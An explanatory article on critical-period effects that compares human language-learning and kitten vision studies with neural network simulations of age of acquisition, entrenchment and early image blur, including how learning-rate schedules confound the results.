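# Critical-Period Effects in Neural Networks: Does the Timing of Learning Matter?

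## Critical periods in people and animals, and the two explanations

A critical period is a span of life during which an experience, or the lack of it, has a lasting effect that it would not have later. The idea comes from biology, and its best-established case is vision. A young animal that cannot see through one eye for a few weeks may never see well through it, while an adult is largely unharmed by the same treatment. In 1959 Wilder Penfield and Lamar Roberts applied the idea to human language, and in 1967 Eric Lenneberg popularised it, arguing that the maturing brain loses its capacity for ordinary language learning around puberty. Linguists and psychologists have disagreed ever since about whether language has such a period, when it ends and what ends it.

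Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Researchers brought them into this argument because ordinary networks learn but do not mature as brains do. If the timing of an experience still affects a network, then learning alone can produce such an effect, but if timing makes no difference, learning alone may not be enough. The strength of either inference depends on which of several human patterns the network is meant to match.

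### Several patterns under one name

Researchers use "critical period" in different senses. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), use it as a neutral label for the poorer results of adult learners, whatever the cause. Hernandez and Bodet (2021), in *What Does a Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition Mean?*, a summary of their reply to that study, mean a period of heightened learning and neural change tied to a particular skill, so their definition includes a claim about the brain. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, avoid the ambiguity by using the term critical-period *effects*. From here on, "critical-period effect" means that later performance observably depends on when an experience occurred, whatever the cause.

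The term "critical period" covers at least four effects. People who have no accessible language in early childhood end up with a weaker command of their first language (L1). People who begin a second language (L2) late in life usually end up less proficient than people who began it early. People who lose contact with their L1 tend to lose the language only if contact stopped in childhood. Linguists call this loss attrition. Degraded sensory input early in life can cause lasting harm that the same degradation would not cause later, which is an early-deficit effect.

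Evidence for a critical period in one kind of learning is not evidence for one in another. Almost every hearing child is exposed to a first language from birth, so researchers cannot test for a critical period in first-language learning in the general population, as *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out. The evidence comes largely from deaf people who began learning a sign language late. Hartshorne and colleagues say that their second-language data do not settle how age affects first-language learning.

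*Age effects in second language acquisition* (Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney, 2023) compares two groups for attrition, the loss of a first language (L1). Young international adoptees can lose their L1 completely, while Jewish children who left Germany between the ages of 11 and 15 and joined English-speaking families kept their German, some after 50 years without contact. A general loss of plasticity, meaning a learner's capacity to change in response to new input, would explain both why adults struggle with a new language and why they keep the old one. But a learner could also struggle with a second language because L1 habits get in the way, and still forget L1 once nobody around them speaks it.

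### Eye closure in kittens

The evidence is strongest for the early-deficit effect, because experimenters could choose which animal lost its sight, in which eye and when. In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel stitched one eyelid of very young kittens shut, opened it two or three months later, and then recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, most of these cells respond to both eyes. In the deprived kittens, nearly all of them responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the animals behaved as if blind in the other one. Closing an adult cat's eye, even for much longer, had no comparable effect.

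By 1970 Hubel and Wiesel had worked out when kittens are vulnerable by closing one eye at different ages. Vulnerability began quite suddenly around the start of the fourth week of life, stayed high until some point between the sixth and eighth weeks, and disappeared at around three months. At the peak, closing an eye for three or four days was enough to shift the cells' responses towards the open eye. Reopening the closed eye brought only limited recovery.

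Closing both eyes damaged the cells' responses less than doubling the effect of closing one eye would predict, so disuse alone cannot fully explain the damage. The two eyes also compete for the same cells, and when one eye sends good signals while the other sends none, the active eye takes over most of them. Inputs to an artificial network can also compete for shared units.

Biologists know a fair amount about what opens and closes this period, much of it from mice and rats. Plasticity in the visual cortex seems to begin when certain inhibitory cells, which damp the activity of their neighbours, reach a particular stage of development. Mice that lack an enzyme for making the inhibitory transmitter GABA do not show the normal effect of eye closure, and a drug that strengthens inhibition restores it. Other changes then limit plasticity. A mesh of proteins and sugars called the perineuronal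 net forms around the inhibitory cells, and when experimenters dissolved it in adult rats, closing one eye shifted the cortex again. Proteins associated with myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, also limit plasticity. Visual experience, as well as age, helps to close the period, since cats that grow up in the dark stay plastic well past the usual age.

Nobody has found an equivalent mechanism for language. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney write that no genetic or neurobiological mechanism that limits language learning has yet been identified. Hartshorne and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the idea of a critical period, say that the data on neural maturation are too sparse to match any known process to the decline they measured.

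### Late second-language learners

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to emigrate at age 4 or age 24, so most studies of late second-language (L2) learners compare people who had already started at different ages. The researchers choose people with years of practice and test how proficient they became.

A 1989 study by Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport framed the debate. Seol (2005) describes it in detail in *The Critical Period in the Acquisition of L2 Syntax*. Johnson and Newport tested 46 native speakers of Korean or Chinese who had moved to the United States at ages ranging from 3 to 39, half before 15 and half after 17. All had lived there for at least five years and were students or staff at a university. They listened to 276 recorded English sentences, about half of them ungrammatical, and judged whether each was acceptable. The sentences covered 12 basic rules, such as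 those for plurals, past tense, articles and word order.

Scores fell with age of arrival, with a correlation of −0.77 across the whole group. Johnson and Newport gave more weight to how this relation differed between age groups. People who had arrived between 3 and 7 scored like native speakers. For those who arrived between about 8 and 16, scores fell steadily with age. Those who arrived later had low, scattered scores with no significant relation to age of arrival. Johnson and Newport took this pattern as a sign of maturation, because if a process in the brain finishes at around puberty, it should make no difference whether somebody starts learning the language at 20 or at 30.

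Later studies also found that scores fell with age of arrival, but they differed on the shape of the decline. Robert DeKeyser, with 57 Hungarian speakers, again found a strong contrast between early and late arrivals. David Birdsong and Michelle Molis gave the original test to 61 Spanish speakers and found that scores kept falling with age of arrival among people who had arrived as adults, and that some late arrivals performed like natives. Seol's partial replication, with 34 Korean speakers, gave what Seol calls modest support. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, argued that much of this literature had used the wrong statistics, because the hypothesis predicts a bend in the curve and not just a decline with age. Vanhove looked for bends in two published datasets and did not find the predicted pattern consistently across languages.

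Sample size explains much of the disagreement. Hartshorne and colleagues drew thousands of simulated studies from their own much larger dataset. With 69 people per study (Johnson and Newport's total, including native speakers), the results varied so widely that nearly all the conflicting published findings fell within the range expected from chance.

That larger dataset came from an online grammar quiz that offered to guess a visitor's native language and dialect of English. People shared the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and it drew 669,498 usable responses. The main analyses compared 246,497 people who grew up speaking only English, 45,067 who learned it mainly in English-speaking countries (including some bilingual from birth), and 266,701 who learned it elsewhere. Scores were based on 95 items on which adult native speakers from 13 dialect groups largely agreed.

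Hartshorne and colleagues wanted a large sample so they could separate two quantities that earlier work had conflated: ultimate attainment, the level a person finally reaches, and learning ability, how fast a person of a given age picks up grammar. In their example, learning ability collapses at 15 and a language takes ten years to master. Attainment would then start to fall for anyone who began after the age of 5, because a child who began at 6 would have only nine years before the collapse. A researcher looking at final scores would place the decline in ability ten years too early.

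To recover the hidden ability curve they fitted a simple model of learning. Writing *g* for grammatical proficiency on a scale from 0 to 1, *t* for current age, *r* for learning rate at a given age and *E* for how much English a type of learner hears relative to monolinguals, the model has

d*g*/d*t* = *E* · *r*(*t*) · (1 − *g*)

starting from zero at the age of first exposure. (They state it in the equivalent integrated form.) Each year a learner closes some fraction of the remaining gap to full mastery, and *r* sets the fraction. The model keeps *r* constant up to an age *t*<sub>c</sub> and then lets it fall along an S-shaped curve whose steepness and position the data determine. Since *t*<sub>c</sub> could be any age, including birth, the model could in principle fit a lifelong decline as well as a late one.

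In the best-fitting model, *t*<sub>c</sub> was 17.4 years. This model explained 89% of the variance, compared with 66% for a model with a constant learning rate. Final attainment began to decline much earlier, in people who started learning after about age 10 to 12, because even native speakers needed around 30 years to reach their ceiling and late starters had too few years left before their learning slowed.

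Two reanalyses followed. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, enlarged the sample to 1,131,401 and answered the objections that the original model favoured sharp drops and that raw scores treat every question as equally informative. Using a more flexible curve and a scoring method that accounts for each item's difficulty, they estimated that the learning rate had fallen by 5% at 17.9 years (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 18.6). Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, went back to the original data and fitted each type of learner separately. For monolinguals, bilinguals and people immersed in English early, a smooth decline fitted better than a break. Only two groups showed a break, people who began immersion later (at 19.0 years) and people who had learned outside English-speaking countries (at 18.6 years).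 Van der Slik and colleagues attributed these breaks to schooling.

The dispute is largely over whether one curve should describe all learners. Doubling the sample does not settle that, and a break that appears only in some kinds of learner looks less like a universal biological event. Hartshorne and colleagues had already allowed for a social explanation, since many people leave school and start work at 17 or 18. In all the reanalyses, people who start later still usually end up less proficient. That cruder finding is probably the better one to compare with networks anyway, because a network has no obvious counterpart to the age of 17.4 years.

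### Why age is hard to isolate in people

Researchers cannot find subjects who differ in starting age but match in both current age and years of exposure, because a person's current age is the age at which they started the language plus the years since. If two 30-year-olds started English at 5 and 20, one has had 25 years of it and the other 10. Comparing them after ten years each means testing one at 15 and the other at 30. With a large sample and a model, researchers can separate the influences statistically, but only by assuming something about how learning progresses, for instance that there is a finite grammar to master. Chen and Hartshorne grant that this assumption can be challenged.

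The effect of L1 experience is even harder to separate from that of brain maturation, because most late learners have spent roughly their whole lives using L1 before they start L2. If a woman whose first language has no articles moves to Canada at 25 and never quite masters English articles, we can't tell from her test scores whether her brain had matured past the point of learning them or whether 25 years of using her first language interfered.

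Learners' circumstances and motivation also change with age. Child immigrants go to school in the new language, hear it for hours a day from many speakers and badly want to fit in with other children, while their parents may work among people who share their first language. *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism* therefore treats age of acquisition as a "meta-variable" that stands in for a learner's cognitive, linguistic and social condition at the start. *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* goes further and attributes the gap between early and late learners mainly to the quantity and quality of what they hear.

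Some evidence supports that view. In a study of 240 Korean immigrants that Seol reviews, the effect of age of arrival on grammar scores was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for variables such as American schooling and use of English. But age of arrival largely determines how much American schooling a person gets, so their effects are hard to separate. Starting young also seems to help very little without much exposure. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney report that children who took foreign-language classes from age 8 to 14 did no better than children who took them from 11 to 14, despite three more years of lessons.

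### Maturation or experience

There are two competing kinds of explanation for these facts. In the maturational account, plasticity declines on a biologically set timetable, and this decline causes critical-period effects. In versions specific to language, children have an inborn apparatus for acquiring grammar, often called Universal Grammar, and adults have lost access to some or all of it. Other versions attribute the decline to general changes in the brain, such as the spread of myelin or the pruning of unused connections between neurons, which peaks in late childhood and adolescence.

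On the experiential account, learning itself reduces plasticity. As a learner settles into one language, their settings come to suit it, and the better those settings work, the less readily they change. This resistance of early-learned settings to later change is usually called entrenchment, and the idea owes much to small network simulations. The account doesn't require a biological timetable, so on the pure version, a learner who reached 30 without having learned anything relevant should still be as plastic as a child.

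Constantinescu and colleagues note that few researchers hold either account in its pure form. Pruning may follow a biological schedule while experience determines which connections are removed, and the dark-reared cats suggest that experience can also shift the schedule. The human age curve does not clearly favor either account. If learning ability stays level until 17, as Hartshorne and colleagues estimate, that is evidence against both the simplest experiential account, in which interference from L1 builds up a little every year, and biological explanations based on a process that finishes in early childhood or at puberty. If the decline is smooth instead, as van der Slik and colleagues find for several groups, the gradual versions of both accounts become plausible again.

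Constantinescu and colleagues therefore draw from this literature two stronger claims that experiments on a neural network could refute. The strong innate claim holds that innate learning constraints are necessary to explain critical-period effects. It underlies the argument that the effects are themselves evidence for something like Universal Grammar, since no general-purpose learner would change so drastically by itself. The strong experiential claim holds that critical-period effects are a necessary consequence of successful statistical learning, which means learning to pick up regularities from data well. Mark Seidenberg and Jason Zevin called the underlying idea a "paradox of success", because learning that generalises well creates the conditions for its own loss of flexibility.

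Each claim is universal, so one good counterexample would refute it. A general-purpose network that shows the effects with no timetable built in would refute the strong innate claim, and a network that learns its languages well without showing them would refute the strong experiential claim. Both claims could easily be false, if some statistical learners develop the effects and others do not. Refuting one claim also does not establish the opposing account for human beings. A network that learns a late L2 without trouble shows that successful learning need not produce an onset effect, but it is only weak evidence about whether learning produces one in the human brain.

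### How a network learns, and what counts as its age

What a network knows resides in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple units influences others. Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives a small batch of examples, produces its outputs, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong they were. For a language model, a network trained to predict text, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the words that actually occurred. The training program then works out in which direction to nudge every weight so as to reduce the loss, and nudges it. That is one training step. In the simplest version it is

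new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η is the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. An epoch is one pass through the whole body of training data, and may take anything from a handful of steps to many thousands.

Engineers usually vary the learning rate during training. A common schedule raises it briefly at the start and then lowers it until the end, so that the network makes large corrections early and small ones late. A network first trained on L2 near the end of such a schedule takes smaller steps than one that started L2 early, and for that reason alone it will learn less from each example. The schedule therefore acts as a maturational timetable, and an onset effect in such a network reveals little about what learning does by itself. Restarting the schedule when L2 training begins removes this handicap,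 but the larger steps can also speed up the loss of L1.

A network trained on one task often learns a related one faster or better than a network starting from scratch, because some of what it has learned carries over. This effect, called transfer, would make a late L2 easier to learn. Networks also show catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of an earlier skill when training moves entirely to a new one. This resembles the adoptees' loss of L1 far more than the German-speaking teenagers' retention of it. Given these two effects, one might expect an ordinary network to show neither the human L2 pattern nor the human attrition pattern, but most research on transfer and forgetting did not vary when a language first appears while keeping the total amount of practice fixed.

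In such an experiment, "age" means the amount of training a network has already had when the new experience begins. Researchers may count it in steps, words or epochs; Constantinescu and colleagues use epochs. This measure is useful because it reflects only accumulated experience, whereas years of life and years of learning cannot be separated so easily in a person. The analogy is limited because an untrained network corresponds at best to a newborn, however long it is stored, so waiting before training it on a first language has no effect. To imitate a late L1 learner, a researcher would have to train the network first on something other than language, and Constantinescu and colleagues leave that case out for this reason.

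An onset effect is worse final performance on a language because learning it began later, despite equal practice. To detect one, a researcher has to train the early and late learners on the same L2 text for the same number of passes, using networks of the same size and the same learning-rate treatment. Constantinescu and colleagues compare a network that alternates between two languages from the beginning with one that completes all its L1 epochs before starting L2. By the end, both have seen the same amount of each language.

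Even this design leaves the comparison uneven. The late starter trains only on L2 for the second half of training, right up to the test. That recent practice may raise its L2 score, and the lack of L1 practice certainly exposes its L1 to forgetting. Letting L1 continue alongside L2 is closer to the life of most bilingual people, but the late starter then gets more L1 training in total than the network that learned both from the start. In networks and people alike, changing the starting date also changes some other part of the learning history, but with a network the researcher can choose which part and rerun the experiment with the other choice.

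## Small network simulations of age of acquisition

Psychologists first used this kind of control to study single words. Adults recognise and say words they learned early in life faster than words they learned later, a difference called the age-of-acquisition effect. The effect may only reflect practice, because a word learned at 3 has had more years of use than one learned at 13, and the words children learn first tend to be common ones. Researchers used small networks to try to find out whether order still matters when practice is equal, which is a small version of the question about onset effects. Their simulations provided the mechanism for the experiential account.

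In *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000) showed that whether a network favours what it learned first or last depends on the training schedule. Some psychologists had concluded that networks could not explain age-of-acquisition effects, because catastrophic forgetting favours whatever a network learned last. Ellis and Lambon Ralph's network had 100 input units, 100 output units and a layer of 50 hidden units in between. Each input was a random pattern with about a fifth of the units switched on. The network had to copy the pattern to the output with a tenth of the units flipped to the opposite value. The flipped units were chosen at random in advance for each pattern.

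The network first trained on one set of patterns, then on both that set and a second one until performance levelled off. At the end, it still performed better on the early patterns, even when it had seen the late ones far more often in total. But when the late set replaced the early set in training, the network forgot the early patterns.

### Why a committed unit learns slowly

Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed the early advantage to a gradual loss of plasticity. The idea that a unit's own state can reduce its plasticity dates back at least to 1986, when Paul Munro proposed it as a partial explanation of the critical period. In *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, Zevin and Seidenberg (2002) trace the loss to one term in the learning rule. A single output unit is enough to show how this works.

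The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, *x*, and converts this into an activation *o* between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid:

*o* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Suppose the correct output is *t*, either 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error ½(*t* − *o*)². To adjust the weights, the training program needs to know how the loss changes with *x*, which is the product of two slopes. The loss changes with *o* at the rate −(*t* − *o*), and *o* changes with *x* at the rate *o*(1 − *o*), the steepness of the sigmoid at that point. Reversing the sign, since training moves downhill, gives the learning signal:

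(*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*)

Each incoming weight then changes by the product of this signal, the learning rate, and the activity of the sending unit.

Early in training the weights are small and random, so *o* is near 0.5. If the target is 1, the signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Training on the early items makes the weights larger and pushes the activation towards those items' targets of 0 or 1. If a late item then gives the unit much the same input but has the opposite target, so that *o* = 0.99 and *t* = 0, the signal is −0.99 × 0.0099, or about −0.0098. The error is nearly twice as large as before, but the signal is about 13 times smaller. For a target of 0, the signal is largest in magnitude when *o* is two-thirds. Beyond that point, it shrinks as the error grows.

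The unit loses plasticity only by learning, without a timetable, but this effect depends on the loss function. Most language models train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which for a single unit is −[*t* ln *o* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *o*)]. Its slope with respect to *o* is −(*t* − *o*) / [*o*(1 − *o*)]. Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid cancels the factor *o*(1 − *o*) and leaves a learning signal of *t* − *o*. The signal is now 0.5 for the uncommitted unit and −0.99 for the committed, wrong one, so the larger error produces the larger correction.

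The cancellation happens only at the output. The signal a hidden unit receives from the output units is still multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's own sigmoid. That slope is 0.25 at the midpoint but 0.0099 at an activation of 0.99, so a hidden unit near its maximum, called saturated, changes about 25 times more slowly for the same incoming signal. Most current language models use hidden units with other response curves, so even this part of the argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

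It therefore matters which loss the simulations used. Zevin and Seidenberg attribute entrenchment to the factor *o*(1 − *o*) and score their network by squared error, but they do not name the loss used in training. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, reused the network and settings of Ellis and Lambon Ralph and specify only "standard back propagation", which was commonly used with squared error at the time. Monaghan and Ellis (2010), in *Modeling reading development*, provide the clearest case. They trained a reading network with cross-entropy, and words that entered training late still tended to end up with larger errors, so a vanishing signal at the output cannot be the whole explanation.

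Monaghan and Ellis describe a second cause, also drawn from the work of Ellis and Lambon Ralph. By the time training on the late items begins, the network has settled on weights that suit the early items, and it has to fit the late items into that arrangement. Whenever training on the late items moves the weights towards an arrangement that would suit those items better, continued training on the early items moves the weights back.

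The simulation in which the late set replaced the early one supports this explanation. The late patterns overwrote the early ones, which would have survived if early training had simply frozen the weights. The network therefore still had plenty of plasticity, and much of the apparent entrenchment must have come from continued practice on the early set.

### Late items that resemble early ones

Zevin and Seidenberg accepted that networks can entrench early items but doubted that this happens in reading. The patterns in the earlier simulations were random, so the network had to memorise each one with little help from what it had already learned. English spelling is far more regular, so a reader who knows *fist* already knows most of what is needed to read *mist*.

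The simulations separated two quantities that are hard to separate in human data: cumulative frequency, which is how often a word has come up in total, and frequency trajectory, which is how those encounters are spread over time. If age of acquisition matters in its own right, two words with the same cumulative frequency but different trajectories should not end up equally well learned.

The network learned to turn the spellings of 2,891 one-syllable English words into sounds, over ten blocks of 100,000 trials. The training schedule was controlled for 108 words, half of them early and half late. In the first block, each early word appeared about 41 times and each late word about 4 times. The proportions gradually reversed, and by the end the totals per word were 198 for the early group and 196 for the late group. The early words had a small lead at first, but it disappeared, and final error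 was 0.50 for both groups.

Since all these words had regular spellings, Zevin and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 48 strangely spelled ones, such as *beige*, *phlegm* and *scourge*. This time the schedule made a large difference to when the network acquired the words. It acquired the early words about two blocks into training and the late ones nearly seven blocks in, but finished with 85% of each group correct. The late words needed fewer exposures on average (250 against 296), because the network had already learned useful things from the rest of the vocabulary.

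To get a lasting effect, they had to remove the overlap between early and late words. They trained a smaller network on 68 words, split into two lists that never had the same letter or sound in the same position. One list included *cob*, *hop* and *tog*, and the other included *bad*, *pane* and *pat*. Total practice was again equal. The network learned to read every word, but the late list finished with a mean error of 1.13, against 0.74 for the early list. In the last simulation, they rearranged the lists so that both contained the same letters and sounds in the same positions. Both lists then finished at 1.13, and the late words took 52 exposures to learn, down from 270. The overlap therefore made late words much faster to learn and removed the gap between the lists, but it did not lower the late words' final error.

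Monaghan and Ellis thought the larger simulations had made late words too easy to learn. A child's first reading book contains no rare words, whereas Zevin and Seidenberg presented their "late" words occasionally from the start. The network also trained on more than 95% of the vocabulary throughout, as background, which prepared it for the late words. Real words also rarely drop in frequency as steeply as the early group did, because most words that are common in first-grade books are still common in college texts.

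Their own network learned 6,229 words in 14 stages, based on the school grade at which each word becomes common in reading material. After all the words had been introduced, it trained for another 3 million presentations, more than half the total, and by the end it read every word correctly. Late entry still affected its output, mainly for words with misleading spellings, such as *pint*, which someone who can read *hint* and *mint* will probably get wrong. On a set of test words like these, the network's output was 0.038 away from the target for late words and 0.018 for early ones. For regular words, late ones were slightly closer to the target, at 0.015 compared with 0.020 for early ones.

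Early words might just be easier to learn, so Monaghan and Ellis also trained networks after randomly shuffling the frequencies among the words. The point at which a word entered training still predicted its final error, even with statistical controls for total practice and other properties. The school grade at which children would normally meet the word did not predict greater difficulty. This seems a fair answer to the objection, and it narrows the dispute considerably, because both teams now expect little or no disadvantage for a late word that follows rules the network has already learned.

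Lambon Ralph and Ehsan tested the role of the task by training the same network on four kinds of pattern. Training began with half of the 200 patterns and added the other half after 750 of the 5,000 epochs. When the outputs had no relation to the inputs, the early patterns kept a large advantage. When the network had to copy the input, with or without some random changes, the advantage was smaller. It was very small, but statistically reliable, for word-like patterns built from reusable parts that mostly kept the same form in the output. Late patterns had 15% fewer training passes, so extra practice may explain some of the early patterns' advantage. But this difference was the same for all four kinds of pattern, so it cannot explain why the advantage varied so much between them.

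They then looked for the same contrast in people. Forty-four students were given the same 80 nouns, and half named pictures while half read the words aloud. The link between an object and its name is arbitrary, while spelling mostly predicts sound. Students took 226 milliseconds longer to name pictures of late-learned things than early-learned ones, about a fifth of the average naming time, but showed no reliable difference in reading. A later set of simulations, *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges* (2012), combined the two teams' methods and again found only limited effects of frequency trajectory in reading.

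### From single words to a second language

At the end of their article, Zevin and Seidenberg extend the argument to second languages, though they did not train a network on two languages. They argue that knowledge of a first language (L1) does not predict a second (L2) very well, so learning an L2 late should resemble learning the list of words with no overlap. They see the "sensitive period" for language as an extreme age-of-acquisition effect, caused by success in learning L1. They compare L2 learners to the zebra finch, a songbird that has trouble acquiring new song once it has mastered its own. This reasoning underlies the strong experiential claim and the phrase "paradox of success", which Seidenberg and Zevin used in 2006.

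If entrenchment depends on how far early learning carries over, as they argue, the onset effect should be smaller for an L2 that shares much of its structure with L1, such as Spanish after Italian, than for an unrelated one. Exceptions should occur where the two languages look alike but differ, just as *pint* looks like *mint* but is pronounced differently. For example, the French and Spanish words for milk, *lait* and *leche*, have the same origin, but the French noun is masculine and the Spanish one is feminine. A French speaker who assumes that related nouns share a gender will often be right, but will get this one wrong. A related L1 may therefore make some parts of L2 easier and others harder, which a single measure of the languages' similarity would not capture.

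Human evidence on late-learned words poses a problem for this account. Monaghan and Ellis cite a study by Izura and Ellis of native Spanish speakers who had learned English as a second language. The age at which participants had learned a word, in either language, affected how fast they judged translations. This counts against a childhood window as the cause, since they had learned even their earliest English words after early childhood. But it also suggests that learning a new vocabulary produces a new age-of-acquisition effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning a first language permanently uses up the learner's plasticity.

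In *A neural network model of the effects of entrenchment and memory development* (2012), Monner and colleagues trained networks on grammatical gender in Spanish and French. The networks had to learn which gender a noun has and how other words agree with it. The researchers wanted to separate the build-up of a first language (L1) from the growth of memory, since the two almost always happen together in a child. Their networks were recurrent, meaning that activity feeds back into the network and lets it hold on to earlier parts of its input, and included groups of units that served as working memory. Some networks started small, like a child, and gained units and connections as they learned, while others had a fixed, adult-like size from the beginning. The researchers also varied how long a network trained on L1 before starting the second language (L2).

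The longer the delay, the lower the network's final proficiency in L2, which Monner and colleagues attribute to entrenchment of L1. French and Spanish are closely related, so shared ancestry evidently does not remove the effect, at least in a part of grammar where the two languages often differ. The effect was smaller when the network's memory grew during learning. This fits the "less-is-more" hypothesis, which holds that children learn language well partly because their limited memory makes them start with small pieces. Later simulations of "starting small" have tested that idea separately. If both findings carry over to people, an adult beginner is held back by both an entrenched L1 and a memory that has finished growing, so experience and maturation would both contribute to the onset effect. A follow-up, *Modeling the effects of entrenchment and memory development on second language acquisition*,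 extended the approach to more languages and to the task of finding word boundaries, and describes earlier computational findings on both factors as mixed.

All these networks are tiny, which may be part of the reason they show the effect. With 50 hidden units for 200 random patterns, the late items have to share units that the early ones already use. A network with more capacity might have room for both. The tasks, reading single words aloud and assigning gender to nouns, also leave out most of what a late language learner has to master. Sentences contain many more regularities that could carry over from L1.

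The effects are also small. In the reading simulations where late words ended up worse off, the network read them all correctly, and the disadvantage showed only in how closely its output matched the target. Researchers take that as a stand-in for slower responses. But an adult learner who still leaves out English articles after twenty years is making errors, which is different from naming a picture a fraction of a second late. Some small networks do lose the ability to change. In Randall O'Reilly and Mark Johnson's model of imprinting in chicks, once the network had seen enough of one object, no amount of training on another could shift its preference. That network used self-organising learning, without target outputs. In the networks that learned from their errors, as modern language models do, late items were at a disadvantage but could still be learned. Only much larger text models could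 test whether that disadvantage grows or shrinks when the late item is a whole language.

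## Blurring images early in training

Experiments on image networks have found a much larger effect of timing than those on the reading networks did. In the image experiments, researchers degrade all of the training material for a while and then restore it, rather than holding back part of it as in the reading experiments.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017; final version 2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto modelled the founding experiment on cataracts in infancy. A cataract clouds the lens of the eye, and a child whose cataract is removed late may never see normally with that eye. Their network learned to sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into ten classes such as ships, cats and trucks. To imitate the cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which keeps the rough shapes and colours but destroys fine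 detail. The network trained on blurred images for the first *t*<sub>0</sub> epochs and then on the originals for another 160. This gave it as many clean images as a control network that never had any blur, however long the blur lasted.

If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 epochs, the harm was severe, with the finished network making up to three times as many errors as the control.

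A longer blur also means a later start on clean images, so this design can't separate the length of the deficit from its timing. Achille and colleagues therefore also ran a version with a fixed 40-epoch blur that began at different points in training. This showed an early-deficit effect in the strict sense, with the blur doing the most harm at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing fast, and little or none once accuracy had begun to level off.

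They compare both curves with published ones for kittens with one eye closed, and the shapes are very similar. The comparison is limited because this network had a single input, so it had nothing like the competition between the two eyes.

### What blur teaches the network

Some early deficits did no lasting harm. When Achille and colleagues turned the training images upside down, or gave each class another class's label, the network soon returned to normal accuracy once they corrected the images or labels. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, so the lower layers of the network, which detect these, learn much the same features as they would from upright images. Adjusting to the corrected labels requires changes only at the very top of the network.

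Replacing every image with random noise did harm, but less than blurring, even though a blurred photograph of a cat contains some information about cats and noise contains none. Achille and colleagues argue that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that photographs have no fine structure, while one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs. They point to a similar result in animals, where rearing in darkness does less damage than abnormal vision in the light.

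The filters in the network's first layer support this explanation. Each filter is a small pattern of weights that responds to a matching pattern of pixels. A network trained normally developed many filters for sharp detail, but one trained on blurred images developed only smooth ones. If the clean images came too late, the network never developed the sharp filters.

This result is hard to reconcile with the argument from the reading networks, which learned late words less well when those words had nothing in common with early ones. Noise has nothing in common with photographs, yet early training on noise did less harm than early training on blurred images. Blur is more like the spelling of *pint*, because what the network learned first works fairly well on the new material but is wrong in the details.

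Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested a much wider range of early corruptions at a fixed, moderate severity. Changes to brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap in final accuracy. Fog, snow and ordinary blur lowered it by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, heavy JPEG compression and frosted-glass distortion lowered it by more than two. The ranking also depended on severity. At moderate severity, Gaussian noise added to the images did more damage than pixelation or Gaussian blur after 140 epochs, but at the highest severity it did the least damage of the three. Pawlak attributes this to the kind of detail each corruption removes. Added noise mostly disturbs the finest detail, while strong blur or pixelation also removes medium-sized structure.

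### The learning rate

Achille and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. The effect does not depend on photographs or on a network designed for images, because a plain network trained on handwritten digits also showed it. It also doesn't seem to come from a fading learning signal, which was one source of entrenchment in the small simulations. The critical period was even more sharply defined in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network whose shortcut connections help the signal reach the lower layers. When they measured the signal reaching the first layer late in training, blur seemed, if anything, to increase it. Switching to Adam, a training method that rescales each weight's steps to compensate for large or small gradients, made little difference.

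Adding layers made the harm from blurring worse, and *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports the same pattern. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each step, made the critical period longer and less sharp. So the figure of 40 to 60 epochs is specific to one network and one set of training conditions.

The hardest explanation to exclude is the learning-rate schedule. In the ResNet version, the rate started at 0.1 and was multiplied by 0.97 after every epoch, whether the images were blurred or not. After *n* epochs it was

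0.1 × 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>

so a network that spent longer on blurred images had a smaller learning rate when the clean ones arrived.

| Blur ends after | Learning rate at that point | Reduction from the control's starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 0.1 | none |
| 40 epochs | 0.030 | 3.4 times |
| 60 epochs | 0.016 | 6.2 times |
| 100 epochs | 0.0048 | 21 times |
| 140 epochs | 0.0014 | 71 times |

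After 100 epochs of blur, the network's learning rate is 21 times lower than the control's at every matching stage of clean training. Summed over the 160 clean epochs, the learning rates come to about 3.3 for the control and 0.16 for the network that started with blurred images. The learning-rate schedule may also help explain why late blur looks harmless, since blurred images introduced at epoch 100 can do little to overwrite what the network has learned.

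To test whether the falling learning rate explained the critical period, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate. The critical period took longer to unfold but still appeared, so the effect does not require a falling rate. However, the constant rate was 0.001, whereas the original network's rate started at 0.05 and would have taken about 128 epochs to fall that far. Because the constant-rate network took small steps throughout, the experiment does not show how much damage large steps could have repaired.

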